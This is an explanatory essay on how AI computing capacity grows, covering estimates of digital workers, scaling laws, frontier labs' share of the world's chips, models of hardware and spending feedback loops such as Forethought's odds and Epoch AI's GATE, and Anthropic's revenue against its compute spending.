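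AI agents need a lot of memory. An agent working on a large program may run for hours, and at each step the model needs access to everything so far. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that such long sessions now make up most of the traffic on commercial systems. In the sessions tested, over 95% of the input was already in the cache, so the chips had to store and fetch it but not process it again. In Epoch AI's example, the cache for 8,000 tokens takes up 280 megabytes. At that rate, a session of a million tokens, the length that AgentX tests, would need about 35 gigabytes.

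This is why the capacity to run agents grew faster than computing power. In a year, it grew 4.6-fold on the Inference Performance Index, which Li introduced in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026), while computing power in H100e grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per H100e therefore rose about 1.8-fold. Agent capacity was doubling every five and a half months, compared with almost nine months for computing power.

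Extending the 4.6 figure far into the future would be risky. In its May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI put growth in computing power at 3.4 times a year and growth in memory bandwidth at 4.1 times. As long as bandwidth limits chips, inference capacity can grow at close to the faster rate. Eventually arithmetic becomes the limit again, and capacity can only grow as fast as computing power. When Epoch AI modelled short and long requests with a model of fixed size, capacity grew close to 3.4 times a year for both. Some of the gain in Li's figure may also have come from Nvidia's move from linking eight chips in a server to linking 72 in a rack, a jump in scale that would be hard to repeat every year.

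### How many digital workers the chips could run

Todd counts AI workers rather than operations per second. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* tried to convert operations per second into workers, and estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

Epoch AI first estimated how many tokens OpenAI's models could produce in a day. OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100e at the time and used about 44% of it for inference. Epoch AI assumed that these chips ran at 5% to 30% of their peak speed and that GPT-5, then OpenAI's main model, needed 100 billion to 600 billion operations per token. That gives 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate based on the number of messages ChatGPT sends was about 20 trillion, and the combined median was 19 trillion.

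The second step is to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work, and the estimates differ widely. People think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. On that basis, OpenAI could have run 80 million workers. But GPT-5 often needs more tokens than that to do a day's work. On software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, it used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods to get its estimate of 7 million.

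These worker equivalents apply only to tasks that the model can do. GPT-5 could not have replaced 7 million employees, because most jobs include tasks it could not do. The range is so wide that the estimate is of little use as a headcount, but it helps show what the number depends on. For example, if a new model can do the same task with half the tokens, the number of workers doubles without any new chips.

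Li and Bye (2026) made a newer estimate for the whole industry in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*. They used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many GB300-class chips manufacturers could make, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip could run at once. With today's most capable models, the agents would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. Because an agent can work all 168 hours of the week, these would match the hours of 8 billion people working 40 hours each.

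The choice of model thus changes the answer by a factor of 11 or more, equivalent to at least three and a half doublings of the number of chips. The length of requests also matters. Epoch AI estimated in May that the world's GB200s and GB300s could together produce 20 billion tokens a second serving Kimi K2.6 with requests of 8,000 tokens. With requests of 128,000 tokens, the total would be only 500 million.

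Todd's figure of 270 million workers comes from a hypothetical future in his article for 80,000 Hours. He starts with 10 million digital workers and imagines that AI research speeds up so much that three years of progress happen in one. Each year, better algorithms have more than tripled the number of models that a given set of chips can run, so three years of progress multiplies the workers by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, on the same chips. He then assumes that chip production doubles, which gives 540 million workers a year later.

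The arithmetic in that last step is correct if production has been doubling for some time, because the stock then doubles too. Doubling is also a cautious assumption by recent standards. If the stock tripled, as it did in 2025, 270 million workers would become 810 million. With the 4.6-fold growth that Li found for agents, they would become 1.2 billion. If production instead stayed flat after growing 2.5-fold a year, there would be about 430 million.

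Todd also expects the additional training compute to make these workers smarter, but one common way to make a model smarter is to make it larger, and a larger model needs more operations for each token. By a widely used rule of thumb, a model's size should grow with the square root of its training compute. Doubling the training compute would then make the model 1.4 times as large, so doubling the inference compute would be enough to run only 1.4 times as many copies, or about 380 million. Better algorithms may well make up for this, as they have in recent years. But then part of the increase would come from software, and doubling the chips alone would not give both twice as many workers and the full improvement in each one.

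### What additional training compute buys

The number of copies of a model that can run grows in proportion to inference compute. Each doubling of training compute, by contrast, tends to improve a model by about the same amount, so capability rises roughly with the logarithm of training compute.

The reason lies in how models learn. A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and researchers have found that its prediction error falls along a regular curve, known as a scaling law, as training compute *C* grows:

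error = floor + *a* × *C*<sup>−α</sup>

The floor is the error that no amount of training can remove, because text is never completely predictable. The constants *a* and α depend on the model and the data. If α is 0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the removable error by 2<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.966, which reduces it by about 3.4%. The next doubling removes another 3.4% of what remains but takes twice as much additional compute. For small α, the curve is close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. One common explanation for the diminishing returns is that a model learns frequent patterns early but needs far more text to learn rare ones.

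Prediction error is only loosely related to useful ability. The closest thing to a direct measure of that ability is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Epoch AI estimates that compute for training the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The top score on the index has risen linearly since September 2024, by 14 points a year in Epoch AI's data. Since the score has grown linearly while compute has grown exponentially, the score has risen with the logarithm of compute. Fivefold growth is about 2.3 doublings, so each doubling of training compute has coincided with a gain of about six points.

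Compute alone probably contributed fewer than six points. Algorithms also improved over the same years, and the change that September, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, shows how much algorithms can matter. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this technique have gained only six points a year. More recently, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Progress may therefore be speeding up, but that does not mean that each doubling of compute now adds more points.

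For Todd's premise, this means that doubling training compute makes AI workers better by a step rather than twice as good. A step on the index could still be worth a lot to customers, for instance if it makes an agent reliable enough to work alone. But companies have to keep multiplying their compute to keep taking steps of the same size. A stock that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles 1.3 times a year. In the first year after production stopped growing, the stock would grow 1.6-fold, which is only 0.7 doublings, and in the second year it would grow by less than half a doubling. If a fixed share of the stock goes to training, yearly progress from additional training compute would be about half its earlier rate in the first year and about a third in the second, even though the stock was still growing.

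Large training runs also need many chips working closely together, which is one reason companies build such large data centres. From 2019 to 2025 the computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their cost and power needs doubled every year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, as summarised by Epoch AI. Epoch AI finds faster growth since August 2024, with the computing power of the largest site doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year. In September 2024 the largest site was Colossus 1, Elon Musk's data centre in Memphis, with 100,000 H100e. In May 2026 it was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000.

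The largest site can grow faster than world production for a long time because it is a small part of the total. At the end of 2025, the largest site, in New Carlisle, had about 3% of the computing power in operation. The sites now planned would not quite keep up with the trend in the largest site's size, though. The biggest on Epoch AI's list, Meta's Hyperion, is expected to have 3.7 million H100e at the start of 2028, compared with about five million if the trend continued.

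### The frontier labs' share of the world's compute

The companies that build the most advanced models, often called frontier labs, have also been growing faster than the world's stock. A company's compute equals its share of the world's stock times the size of that stock, so

growth of a lab's compute = growth of its share × growth of the world's stock

OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold in 2025 while the stock tripled, so its share must have grown by about half. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for five labs at the end of that year. The last column assumes that 16 million H100e were in operation worldwide.

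| Lab | Compute, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Share of operating stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

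Together they had about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. If the delay between sale and use was two quarters rather than one, only 12 million H100e were running and their share was about half. The remaining compute served smaller developers, people running open models, and systems for uses such as recommendations and video.

The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data centre capacity, which Epoch AI converted into chips using Nvidia's sales. A second calculation, based on the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025, gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million H100e. Anthropic's total is less certain because it relies on a memo in which OpenAI told its own investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts. That would be about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on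 compute that year. Epoch AI thinks that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty is how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the frontier lab.

A lab can gain a larger share of compute without anyone making more chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, by then about 300,000 H100e, and part of its successor, Colossus 2. This shifted compute from SpaceXAI to Anthropic without changing the world's total.

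The largest labs have probably gained more share this year. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Some of that growth may reflect higher prices, since the hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% by May, but most of an increase that large must come from more chips.

How long this can go on depends on the difference between the two growth rates. If a group of labs has a share *s* of the world's compute, it reaches 100% after

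years = ln(1/*s*) / ln(lab growth / world growth)

Epoch AI illustrates this with OpenAI and Anthropic, starting from a combined 20% share of the world's AI compute. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. They would have all of it after 5.6 years, or after 3.4 years if the stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent production. In practice they would have to slow down earlier, since Google, Meta and other owners are unlikely to give up all their chips.

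From then on, the labs' compute could grow only as fast as the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that to keep quadrupling it, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

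## What the hardware feedback loop is and when it would accelerate

The AI industry can continue to more than double its capital spending every year only if money, chip designs and factory capacity keep up. According to the hardware feedback argument, AI's own revenue and labour will provide much of this.

### Three routes from compute to more compute

In the spending loop, AI companies sell what their chips produce and use the proceeds to buy more chips. People can still do all the designing and building.

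In the chip technology loop, AI improves the chips. The main example in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay from the Oxford research institute Forethought, is AI doing all the intellectual work in the research departments of Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and other semiconductor companies. The same number of factories would then make better chips, and AI running on those chips would do more and better research.

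In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips. With full automation, robots would mine and transport the raw materials, and build and operate the fabs. The extra chips are used to train and run better AI, which designs better robots. These routes overlap, since AI revenue can also pay for the research and the fabs.

The software loop, in which AI improves its own algorithms, needs no new chips. But the research needs compute for experiments, and according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), limits on compute may slow it down. A better algorithm can help every chip already in service, while a better chip design helps only the chips made afterward.

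Chip sales can also grow quickly without any loop. Suppose investors expect AI to become hugely profitable, and pay for 2.5 times as much computing power each year for three years. If the models earn nothing in that time and don't help design or make chips, the chips bought in one year contribute nothing to the next year's purchases. Growth lasts only while investors have confidence and money. The two cases would differ if this year's chips turned out to be useless. In a spending loop, next year's purchases would fall along with revenue. If sales depended only on investors' expectations, purchases would fall only if investors noticed and lost confidence.

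AI companies usually pay for chips with a mixture of revenue and investment, because a good model can attract investors long before it makes a profit. This investment is in effect an advance on revenue that the spending loop must eventually produce. Strong chip sales alone can't show whether it will.

### From Good to Forethought

The British mathematician I. J. Good described the basic idea in 1965, in a passage that both Forethought and 80,000 Hours quote. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, so it could design even better ones. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". In the passage, he does not distinguish between better programs and better hardware.

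Twenty years later, Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put a hardware loop into equations. He imagined machines as capable as human computer scientists. Let *c* be the size of the research community, human and artificial, with *c* = 1 at the start. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

d*c*/d*t* = *R* × *x*

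d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* × *c*

In the first equation, the same amount of money buys more researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the price of computing falls faster as the number of researchers grows. Solomonoff chose *A* so that human researchers alone would double *x* every four years. Once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, *x* would double every two years.

In these equations *c* reaches infinity within a finite time, about 11 years if the yearly budget would initially buy a tenth of the human community's capacity. In Solomonoff's example the budget stayed at $10 million a year, so he described a chip technology loop without a spending loop. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down before that point, and expected research capacity to grow at least 100-fold.

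Another weakness of his second equation is its assumption that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however advanced the chips already are. During the 18-fold rise in semiconductor research that Todd cites, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years rather than speeding up. Later models therefore usually allow for ideas becoming harder to find.

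Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, considers money, chips and algorithms together. It centers on effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Training with more effective compute lets AI automate more tasks. According to the slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, this automation has economic impact and attracts investment, which pays for better AI, and it also speeds up hardware research, which makes compute cheaper.

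Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. He based the estimate on how much more effective compute full automation would need and how fast effective compute would grow. For example, if full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the transition takes four years, or less if the feedback loops speed up growth along the way. Davidson's central estimate was about three years.

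He later joined Forethought, whose 2025 essay divides the hardware side into chip technology and chip production. The essay does not treat spending as a separate loop.

### When the loop accelerates

Better computer chips have long powered the tools that engineers use to design the next ones, and this loop has run for decades without explosive growth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that a feedback structure "supplies no growth law by itself". The outcome depends on how much each round of improvement contributes to the next.

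For the spending loop, two numbers determine this. Let *C* be the compute in service, and suppose that revenue is proportional to *C<sup>a</sup>*. Companies spend a fixed share of their revenue on chips, and the new compute they get is proportional to their spending to the power *b*. Combining the two gives

new compute per year = *k* × *C<sup>ab</sup>*

where *k* is a constant. Dividing by *C* gives the growth rate:

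growth rate = *k* × *C*<sup>*ab* − 1</sup>

If *ab* = 1, the growth rate does not depend on *C*, and compute grows exponentially. As compute grows, the growth rate rises if *ab* is greater than 1 and falls if *ab* is less than 1.

With *a* = 1, twice the compute earns twice the revenue. With *b* = 1, twice the money buys twice the compute, as it would at a fixed price. The value of *b* can be above 1 if larger orders fund research and more efficient production, or below 1 if buyers bid up the price of scarce chips. Todd's third and fourth premises put both numbers above 1, but acceleration only requires their product to be above 1. For example, if *a* were 0.8 and *b* were 1.5, the product would be 1.2.

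At *ab* = 1.2, the growth rate is proportional to *C*<sup>0.2</sup>. Each time compute doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes 1/1.15, or about 0.87, times as long. Each case in the table starts with a nine-month doubling, which is close to the recent pace.

| *ab* | Each doubling compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold growth) |
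|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 31 months | 15 years |
| 1.0 | Same length | 9 months | 7.5 years |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 2.6 months | 4.3 years |

In the last case, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than six years. Solomonoff found the same kind of infinity. Since no one can build infinite compute, *a* or *b* would have to fall at some point.

Outside progress can produce steady exponential growth even if *ab* is below 1, so such growth doesn't imply that *ab* is about 1. Suppose chips deliver 30% more computing power per dollar each year for reasons unrelated to AI spending. With *ab* below 1, compute then settles into exponential growth at a logarithmic rate of ln 1.3 / (1 − *ab*). An *ab* of 0.71 would be enough for growth of 2.5 times a year. The loop would be amplifying outside progress, and growth would fade if that progress stopped.

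Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so together. Suppose that doubling AI labour makes chips 2<sup>0.6</sup> times better and software 2<sup>0.6</sup> times better. Each gain is less than a doubling, but together they multiply to 2<sup>1.2</sup>, which is more than a doubling. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, derive a similar condition for several linked research sectors. Growth becomes explosive if the technological loops and the economic loop, in which higher output funds more research, are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

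Whether the hardware feedback loop would accelerate depends on numbers that nobody has estimated precisely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the acceleration condition for a model with economic feedback as future work.

### What a two-year delay changes

The equation for the spending loop assumes that revenue turns into working chips at once. If the money instead has to go into new fabs that take two years to open, new compute depends on the smaller revenue of two years earlier.

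With *ab* = 1, the delay makes growth much slower, though still exponential. The logarithmic growth rate *r* satisfies *r* = *k* × e<sup>−2*r*</sup>. If *k* is set so that compute would grow 2.5 times a year without the delay, it grows only 1.5 times a year with the delay and doubles in about 20 months rather than nine.

With *ab* = 1.2, growth still accelerates, because the delay doesn't change whether *ab* is above or below 1. But compute can no longer reach infinity by a fixed date, since the amount at any moment depends on a finite amount two years before. To simplify, suppose fabs open in waves every two years. The growth factor in each two-year period is then the previous one raised to the power 1.2. If compute starts out growing 2.5-fold a year, or 6.25-fold per period, it grows 9-fold in the second period, 14-fold in the third and 24-fold in the fourth, equivalent to 3.0-fold, 3.7-fold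 and 4.9-fold a year. Thousandfold growth takes a little over six years, compared with 4.3 years without the delay.

This would be hard to recognise in the early years, because the rise from 2.5 to 3.0 is smaller than the difference between some published estimates of recent growth. Some improvements don't have to wait for a new fab, though. Forethought points out that existing factories can often start making a new Nvidia design without delay, whereas an improvement to ASML's EUV machines helps only after the new machines are built and installed.

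### Forethought's odds and limits

Forethought expects AI to take over software research first. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can observe their own staff doing it and generate the data they need. Chip research is harder to automate because the tasks are more varied and much of the knowledge belongs to specialists who teach it in person. Checking whether an idea works also requires physical experiments. Chip production would come last, since it needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

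The delays follow the same order. Forethought's odds, which it calls very rough, apply to the period after AI has fully automated the work in question.

| Loop | Main delay | Odds of acceleration | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about 3 months | 50% | 10<sup>12</sup> |
| Chip technology | Adapting fabs and making the new chips, many months | 65% | 10<sup>6</sup> |
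| Chip production | Building fabs, years | 80% | 10<sup>5</sup> with energy captured on Earth |
| Software and chip technology | Delays of both | 75% | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| All three | Delays of all three | 90% | 10<sup>23</sup> |

The test behind these odds is whether doubling a loop's inputs more than doubles its output. For chip technology, Forethought starts from historical data showing that each doubling of all research inputs produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar. That rate would easily pass the test, but AI labour replaces only the intellectual part of those inputs. If labour and equipment each have a fixed share of importance in research, and labour's share is *s*, then doubling labour alone produces 5*s* doublings. Labour's share would have to exceed 20% to pass the test. Returns may also fall as chips approach physical limits, which is another reason Forethought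 goes no higher than 65%.

The case for chip production is simpler. If robots can build everything needed to make more robots and chips, twice as many robots can build twice as much. That puts the loop right at the threshold, and any improvement in the robots would push it past. Scarce raw materials could pull it back below, but Forethought notes that innovation has more than made up for scarcity in the past. The argument is consistent with a review of models of full automation by the economists Trammell and Korinek, which found that automating production alone dramatically raises growth across the models, while automating research alone may not.

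Forethought puts the combined odds of acceleration at 90%, which is lower than they would be if the three loops were independent. In that case, the chance that at least one accelerated by itself would be 1 − 0.5 × 0.35 × 0.2, or 96.5%, and combinations of weak loops would raise it further. Forethought presumably thinks that whatever kept one loop from accelerating could well affect the others too.

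These percentages all leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war, which Forethought says make the overall likelihood lower. They also assume that AI will become able to do the work, so a reader who thinks full automation of chip production has a 50% chance would have to halve the 80%. Research may not speed up in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Epoch AI argues that limits on how much research can proceed in parallel could delay an explosion in software, and a chip experiment that occupies a production line for weeks seems at least as hard to speed up.

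Even a loop that accelerates can start slowly. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate progress without the chip production loop, and all three together begin at about the pace of AI progress between 2020 and 2024. In another, software improves about a thousandfold in a rapid burst, then stalls until hardware catches up. In the fastest scenario, the software burst is so large that the resulting AI shortens chip-making delays before progress noticeably slows.

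How far this could go depends on physical limits. Forethought thinks chips could become about 100 times better within the current paradigm, and a million times better if they approached Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. Production could grow 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and another billionfold using all the energy of the Sun. Excluding software improvements and energy captured in space, the million-fold and 100,000-fold gains multiply to 10<sup>11</sup>, which would take almost 28 years to reach at a growth rate of 2.5 times a year.

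Forethought openly speculates about the loop's top speed, suggesting that effective compute might eventually double in a day, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. It mentions fruit flies, which can double their numbers, brains included, within days. This shows that small computing systems can copy themselves quickly but, as Forethought acknowledges, not that factories could make general-purpose chips as fast.

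### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), a paper that presents Epoch AI's Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, simulates how much money a society would put into the loop and what would happen in the rest of the economy meanwhile, which Forethought's odds don't cover. In the model, an imaginary planner divides the world's output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. An increase in effective compute automates more tasks, which raises output and leaves more to invest.

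The computing power that a dollar of hardware buys, *H*, improves with research spending *I*:

growth rate of *H* = *θ* × *H*<sup>−*φ*</sup> × *I<sup>λ</sup>*

Here *θ* is a constant that matches the current rate of progress, *λ* measures how much extra spending helps, and *φ* measures how much harder research becomes as chips improve. The default ratio *λ*/*φ* is 5.2, so in the long run each doubling of research spending brings 5.2 doublings of *H*. But the default *λ* is only 0.14, so doubling spending initially speeds up progress by 10%. After 15 years of doubled spending, *H* would be only about half a doubling ahead of where it would otherwise have been. A return of five in the historical data is therefore compatible with a feedback loop that takes decades to have its full effect. GATE also slows progress as *H* approaches a ceiling 100,000 times above its starting level.

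The stock of compute, *Q*, changes according to

change in *Q* = (spending on chips, net of expansion costs) × *H* − 0.3 × *Q*

The last term removes 30% of the stock each year for chips that fail or become obsolete. The expansion costs represent supply chain bottlenecks, and they rise with the fourth power of the speed of expansion. Their default timescale is two years, which Epoch AI bases on how long fabs take to build. By this formula, replacing lost chips costs 2.3 times the basic price per unit of compute. Doubling the stock in a year costs about 10 times the basic price, and tripling it costs about 18 times.

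That looks too severe. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, while the computing power a dollar bought nearly doubled. Nvidia's prices may already include some of the cost, but hardly a factor of 18.

The formula also shows that *b* can have different values over different periods. If the industry is already doubling its stock every year and suddenly doubles its spending, it gets only about 28% more chips that year. But the cost premium depends on how fast the industry expands relative to its stock, so once the stock has also doubled, the industry can make twice as many chips at the same premium as before.

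The remaining equations turn compute into output. The share of tasks that AI can do rises linearly with the logarithm of effective training compute, reaching full automation at about 3 × 10<sup>36</sup> FLOP by default. Inference compute determines how many digital workers do each automated task. Humans do the remaining tasks, which limit the economy's output. With unlimited AI labour on a third of all tasks, the economy's effective labour would rise only 1.9-fold, or 2.8-fold if the displaced workers moved to the other tasks.

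Even so, the world economy in GATE grows by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and by more than 30% a year once it has automated somewhere between 50% and 70%, according to Potlogea and Ho (2025) in *AI and explosive growth redux*. They consider the default run's 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. According to Todd's summary for 80,000 Hours, output is 30 times larger after 15 years, with 500 billion AI workers.

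Potlogea and Ho then added three frictions: companies capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and displaced workers never change jobs. With all three, growth at 40% automation is 12% a year, about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak. Growth still exceeds 30% around full automation.

This is some evidence that the result doesn't depend on one generous assumption, but the test covers only frictions in the model. In GATE, disembodied AI can replace people in every task without robots. The model also omits AI's effect on research outside computing, and including that effect would make growth faster.

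GATE's clearest failure concerns investment. Under default settings, its planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. Including investor doubts and the research friction lowers that to about 15%, still far above actual spending. Potlogea and Ho can't say exactly why the gap is so large. According to Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which announced the model, much of this spending comes before AI has produced much of value, because the planner anticipates the returns. The early boom therefore resembles chip sales that depend on investors' hopes, but the planner can rely on its forecasts, whereas real companies have to find lenders and eventually customers.

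In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised GATE but called its assumptions about expansion costs controversial. He was more concerned that GATE uses a single fixed number for how well AI and human work complement each other, when AI might start by assisting experienced staff and end up managing or replacing them. The GATE paper lists electricity and advanced chip manufacturing as constraints that its cost formula may not fully capture and that could change when and how widely AI is used.

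## The spending loop: whether more compute earns enough to buy still more

One theoretical reason to expect a strong spending loop is that a company has to train a model only once, no matter how many copies it runs. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu develop this argument in *Train once, deploy many* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI. A company with twice as many chips can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, which improves every copy. Its total output should therefore more than double.

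### Why output could grow faster than compute

The argument relies on a trade-off between training and inference compute. A company can often save inference compute by training more. For example, it can train a small model for longer than usual, or train it on the answers of a larger model, so that each answer it gives takes fewer operations. The company can also train less and use more inference compute, by letting the model make many attempts at each problem.

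Let *T* be training compute, *I* inference compute and *f*(*T*, *I*) the output, such as lines of code of a given quality. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that output is proportional to *I* as long as the model stays the same, because twice as many copies do twice as much work. They also assume that a company can cut training compute by a factor of *x* and keep the same output if it multiplies inference compute by *x<sup>c</sup>*:

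*f*(*T*, *I*) = *f*(*T*/*x*, *I* × *x<sup>c</sup>*)

Setting *x* equal to *T* turns the right-hand side into *f*(1, *I* × *T<sup>c</sup>*). Since output is proportional to inference compute,

output = constant × *I* × *T<sup>c</sup>*

Doubling both training and inference compute multiplies output by 2<sup>1+*c*</sup>. Epoch AI earlier estimated *c* at around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, which would make the factor 4. If *c* were 0.5, the factor would be about 2.8. The essay's example uses *c* = 1 and starts with a model with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP for training and the same for inference.

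| Model | Training compute (10<sup>26</sup> FLOP) | Inference compute (10<sup>26</sup> FLOP) | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Model D has twice the total compute of model A and four times the output.

In practice, companies can trade training compute for inference compute only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten. That may be enough, because a company that doubles both keeps the ratio between them the same. But the gains must end at some point, because if output grew faster than compute forever, generating a token would eventually take less than one operation, which is impossible. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect increasing returns for some number of doublings. Their formula also describes how much compute a model needs for work it can already do, and gives little indication of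 whether more training would let it do new kinds of work.

To show what increasing returns could mean for chip production, they imagine an economy in which AI makes only chips, the chips never wear out, and half of them are always used for training. With *c* = 1 and their starting values, the number of chips first doubles after about 1.05 units of time, then after another 0.65, and then after another 0.43. They acknowledge that many of the assumptions are unrealistic.

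Companies have to sell the output, and the essay mostly leaves out prices. Suppose compute doubles and output quadruples. If the price of a given piece of AI work halves, revenue doubles along with compute. If the price falls by three-quarters, revenue doesn't grow at all. Todd's third premise, that revenue more than doubles, would require the price to fall by less than half.

### Revenue and compute spending since 2024

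So far, revenue has grown faster than spending on compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at a rate of $2.1 billion a year at the start of 2024. By August 2026 the rate was $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), which means it grew about 4.5 times a year. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These rates are close to Todd's.

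Taking the two companies together makes sense because Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 12 times that of a year earlier, while OpenAI's revenue rate roughly tripled between August 2025 and August 2026. The totals are not fully comparable because when customers buy access through a cloud platform, Anthropic counts everything they pay and OpenAI counts only its own share.

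The relationship between compute spending and earnings has been unsteady in Anthropic's recent quarters. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the revenue and operating results below from the company's filings for a stock market listing. The rougher compute figures for the first two quarters come from press reports cited by Epoch AI.

| Anthropic, 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
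|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Compute spending | about $3 billion | about $6 billion | nearly $10 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | −$1.7 billion | +$1.0 billion | −$0.6 billion |

In the second quarter, compute spending doubled and revenue rose 2.4-fold. In the third quarter, compute spending rose by about two-thirds and revenue by only 47%. Anyone who estimated the strength of the loop from a single quarter would reach opposite conclusions depending on which quarter they used.

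Even the long-run figures don't show that more compute caused the growth in revenue, because higher revenue also lets a company rent more compute. Better algorithms and products can raise both by attracting customers and investors. You and Bye suggest that the surge in 2026 may have come from coding agents that became good enough around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Some of the growth also comes from more people starting to use what AI could already do.

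In the spending loop, revenue is proportional to *C<sup>a</sup>*, and the estimate of *a* depends on how much of the revenue growth comes from compute. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. If revenue grows 4.5-fold a year and compute is the only cause, *a* is about 1.1. But if better algorithms and wider adoption would have doubled revenue each year without new chips, compute accounts for only a 2.25-fold rise, and *a* is about 0.6. Nobody has measured the split, so we don't know whether *a* is above or below 1.

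There is better evidence that extra compute currently earns something. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for the tokens they use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), so the company can't sell more without inference compute. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough compute to meet demand. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute on short-term contracts, about half its total, even though it cost significantly more than compute on long-term contracts. Anthropic would be unlikely to pay that premium if it expected the extra chips to sit idle. However, this evidence comes from a shortage, and the next chip may earn much less once it ends.

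### What is left after costs

Revenue can only pay for more chips if some is left after a company's other costs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic had about $9.7 billion of expenses and $4.5 billion of revenue in 2025. Training models accounted for $4.1 billion of those expenses, so the company would have lost money even if it had trained nothing.

By 2026 the company was close to breaking even. Its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges and pay in the form of stock, Anthropic made a profit of 15% of revenue, down from 19% the quarter before, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports. (The much larger net loss, $23.3 billion, was mostly an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into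 shares.)

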